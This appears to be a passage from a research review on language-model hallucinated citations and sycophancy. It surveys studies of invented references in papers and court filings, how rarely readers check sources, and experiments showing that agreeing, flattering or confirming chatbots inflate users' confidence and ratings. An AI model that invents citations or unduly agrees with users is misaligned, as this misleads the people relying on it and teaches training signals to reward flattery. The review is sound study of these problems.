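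Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for several reasons. The program looks only for nonexistent titles, so it misses real titles with invented authors. It also misses real papers that don't support the claim, which they believe is the more common problem. It can miss an invented title if several papers have already copied it. The four collections also contain only part of the scientific literature.

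The estimate depends on the baseline, so it would be too high if something other than language models had made references harder to match after 2022. However, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. These correlations support the view that language models caused the increase, but they don't prove that a model wrote any particular reference.

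The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that search tools and research assistants contributed by making it easy to generate citations automatically. The rise doesn't show that models became less reliable, because the total also depends on how many authors use them. If twice as many authors rely on a model that invents half as many references, the total stays the same.

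Most of the affected papers contained only a few suspect references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accepted a model's list without checking every item. Affected papers also had less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers without unmatched references.

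Existing checks caught few of these references. Moderators at arXiv rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, 85.3% of the references that the researchers attributed to language models survived review and editing. Reference-checking programs could catch many of them, but the programs depend on catalogues, and Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers.

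Other researchers have identified individual cases instead. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) lists about 300 computational linguistics conference papers that contain invented references. Such lists are much shorter than the estimate for all of science, partly because naming a paper requires much stronger evidence than estimating a total.

### Invented cases in court

Invented references have also appeared in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court punished a lawyer who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The problem has continued despite the publicity. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a leading law firm said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in one of its filings.

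A made-up case is relatively easy to expose because the opposing lawyers and the judge have a reason to look it up. But the known examples don't provide an error rate. Estimating one would require checking the citations in a representative sample of filings, including unchallenged ones, and comparing the result with filings from before chatbots.

### Why nobody has counted undue agreement

Anyone can search for an invented reference in a published document years later, without knowing which model wrote it or what the author asked. Undue agreement is harder to identify from the document alone. If a student believes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934 and a chatbot agrees, the essay will contain a wrong date, but a reader can't tell whether the chatbot invented it, confirmed the student's mistake or had no part in it.

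To identify sycophancy, an investigator needs the conversation, which companies have but outside researchers usually don't. Even the full conversation wouldn't show how the model would have answered a neutrally worded question, so someone would have to put that question to the same version of the model. Users noticed the obvious flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but they can easily miss a model agreeing with them about a single date or diagnosis.

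Most audits of products that cite sources can't measure sycophancy, because their questions don't contain a user's mistaken belief. The news questions were neutral, and the research tasks asked for information. Testers could measure prompt deference and capitulation in these products, as researchers have done with models, and check the citations at the same time. Hallucination is easier to count than sycophancy, so without such tests, the estimate of 146,932 invented references doesn't show that hallucination is more common or more harmful.

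## Studies of how people respond to citations and agreement

Readers have to do the final check of a citation themselves, and audits can't show whether they do. Researchers have studied how often readers check citations using browsing records, chat logs and experiments. They have also tested how citations and agreement affect people's opinion of a chatbot, which matters for training because developers use such opinions as rewards.

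### How often readers open a source

Some of the best data on everyday behaviour are about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries with links that appear above some search results. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 U.S. adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

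The true click rate could be slightly higher, because the researchers matched clicks against at most three sources per overview and collected the overviews in April, after the visits. Readers seldom opened references before chatbots either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) found clicks on references in 0.29% of page loads. An editor may have checked a Wikipedia reference, but usually no one has seen a chatbot's answer before the reader does.

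People check references more when asked to judge accuracy, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

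People may check an answer least when it fits what they already believe, so checking by readers may be weakest against sycophancy. In the user study in *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), participants relied on fewer sources when a question matched their views, clicking on an average of 0.48 sources.

Readers can also question the chatbot itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. In about three quarters of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A classifier labelled 28.7% of those replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. The other users carried on, though some may have checked elsewhere. Asking the same model "Are you sure?" can also make it give in and change its answer.

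About 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. The program that detected these references made many mistakes, and correcting for its false positives reduces the ratio to about 16 to 1. The records had also lost some links. For example, about 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had no surviving source.

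### Trust in citations that nobody opens

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. Each of 303 paid participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received links from a Google search for the answer, and others received random links from earlier participants' questions.

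Ding and colleagues report that adding citations to answers increased participants' trust, even when the citations were random. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, and they trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. They could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they looked at random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

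A random citation therefore seems to increase trust mainly when the reader doesn't look at it. But participants chose which answers to check, and they were probably more likely to check answers they already doubted. Random links were also easy to spot, because the address alone could reveal that a link was about another subject. A relevant page that doesn't support the answer is much harder to spot, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether their "valid" links supported the answers.

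### Votes for answers with more citations

*Search Arena*, a public website for comparing chatbots that search the web, provides evidence on that harder case. Users asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

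log-odds of preferring A = strength of A − strength of B + β × (scaled difference in the feature).

For the number of citations, β was 0.209. A one-unit difference on the researchers' scale (not the same as one citation) therefore multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.209, or about 1.23. Between two equally strong models, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

For about 800 conversations, a language model classified each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Voters favoured supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes.

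These are correlations. Voters also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), which have more room for citations of every kind, so voters may have liked the detail rather than the links. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers could separate these effects. Three experts who judged a sample of 100 agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were not simply noise.

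The number of citations is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six models but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%, while GPT-5 cited sources second most often and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. The overall correlation was weak and not significant, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

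### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side in a conflict. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

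The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic reply.

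| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and said they were more likely to return to it. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its influence.

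The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval, which may have made the people who received it more willing to apologise. "Dependence" here means a stated intention to use the chatbot again, not observed use.

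### More confidence without more knowledge

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit their beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with a classic puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot showed another sequence that fitted the rule.

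Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If 1,000 possible sequences fit the true rule and 10 of them also fit the participant's rule, a random choice would produce 8-10-12 one time in 1,000 under the true rule and one time in 10 under the participant's. Even a perfectly rational participant who assumes the choice was random would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the wrong rule by 100. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because of the guess, so the example is not evidence that the guess is right, and the participant grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

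In the experiment, 557 people each worked with one of five versions of the chatbot:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions on sequences, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

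The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. The random condition is the clearest contrast because the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. The version told to praise people had a higher success rate than the ordinary one, so praise doesn't explain the poor results. The comparison of confidence is less certain because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

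Every sequence that the chatbot showed obeys the true rule, so a checker would find no error, just as with one-sided research reports.

Sycophancy can also make people perform worse in practical work. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 novices improve two faulty machine-learning programs, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. With the highly sycophantic chatbot, the novices corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed more unhelpful advice and produced worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

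The study probably overstates how much an ordinary chatbot would gain from being less sycophantic, because an ordinary chatbot would have to find users' mistakes itself. In the study, another model, which had the solutions, identified each user's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots.

### What people's ratings reward

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with mild instructions to be sycophantic, and one with strong instructions to be sycophantic. Without pressure, all four were about equally accurate. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

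The researchers then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the average rating for respect was 3.66 for the objective version and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version also scored lower on satisfaction than all the others, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement, since its instructions affected both. They also couldn't see its greater accuracy, because the topics were matters of opinion.

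Such ratings are a poor training signal against either hallucination or sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the *Search Arena* votes could score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one. One fitted to the ratings from Cheng and colleagues' participants would give higher scores to replies that take the user's side. The novices' ratings would not train it to prefer the chatbot that helped them more. Collecting more ratings would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

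Raters don't always favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues showed people pairs of responses to misconceptions, one a sycophantic response and the other a helpful correction. People usually preferred the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in the Community Alignment dataset chose inappropriate agreement about as often as they rejected it. Raters' votes can therefore be useful when people can recognise the right answer. For harder claims, developers could show raters the evidence, as in WebGPT, and check separately whether it supports the answer.

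### Designs that make checking easier

Developers can make citations easier to check by showing the relevant passage instead of a link to a whole page. GopherCite did this with exact quotations. A quotation can leave out important context, so it helps to show the passage within the original source.

The browser extension in *PageGuide* (2026) marks the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. In a user study, it helped people recognize 86% of correct answers, up from 71%, and 70% of incorrect ones, up from 60%. People also confirmed correct answers faster, in 71 seconds instead of 82.

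Making checks faster can make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts it uses from a question. The highlights cut the average time people took to judge an answer by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds, but also made people more likely to accept the answer. Developers should therefore measure how many wrong answers people catch as well as how quickly they decide.

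More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in an answer without much changing how they edit text. *PaperTrail* (2026) matched each claim in an answer about research papers with evidence from those papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface limited their use of the evidence.

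### Short experiments and everyday use

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and their participants had little to lose from a wrong answer. Batista and Griffiths' participants, for instance, earned $1.10 for a task that typically took about five minutes. People may check more carefully before taking medicine or signing a contract, and less carefully when no researcher is asking them to rate their trust. The experiments are therefore better evidence that citations and agreement can influence people than of how much they do in daily life.

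Studies of short conversations also give mixed results on beliefs. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions. In their second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly. The task involved only two short emails and may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

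Repeated use could strengthen the effects or teach people to discount flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. The researchers concluded that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. The experiment measured attitudes to relationships, so it is unclear whether weeks of agreement would also make people less likely to check a chatbot's facts.
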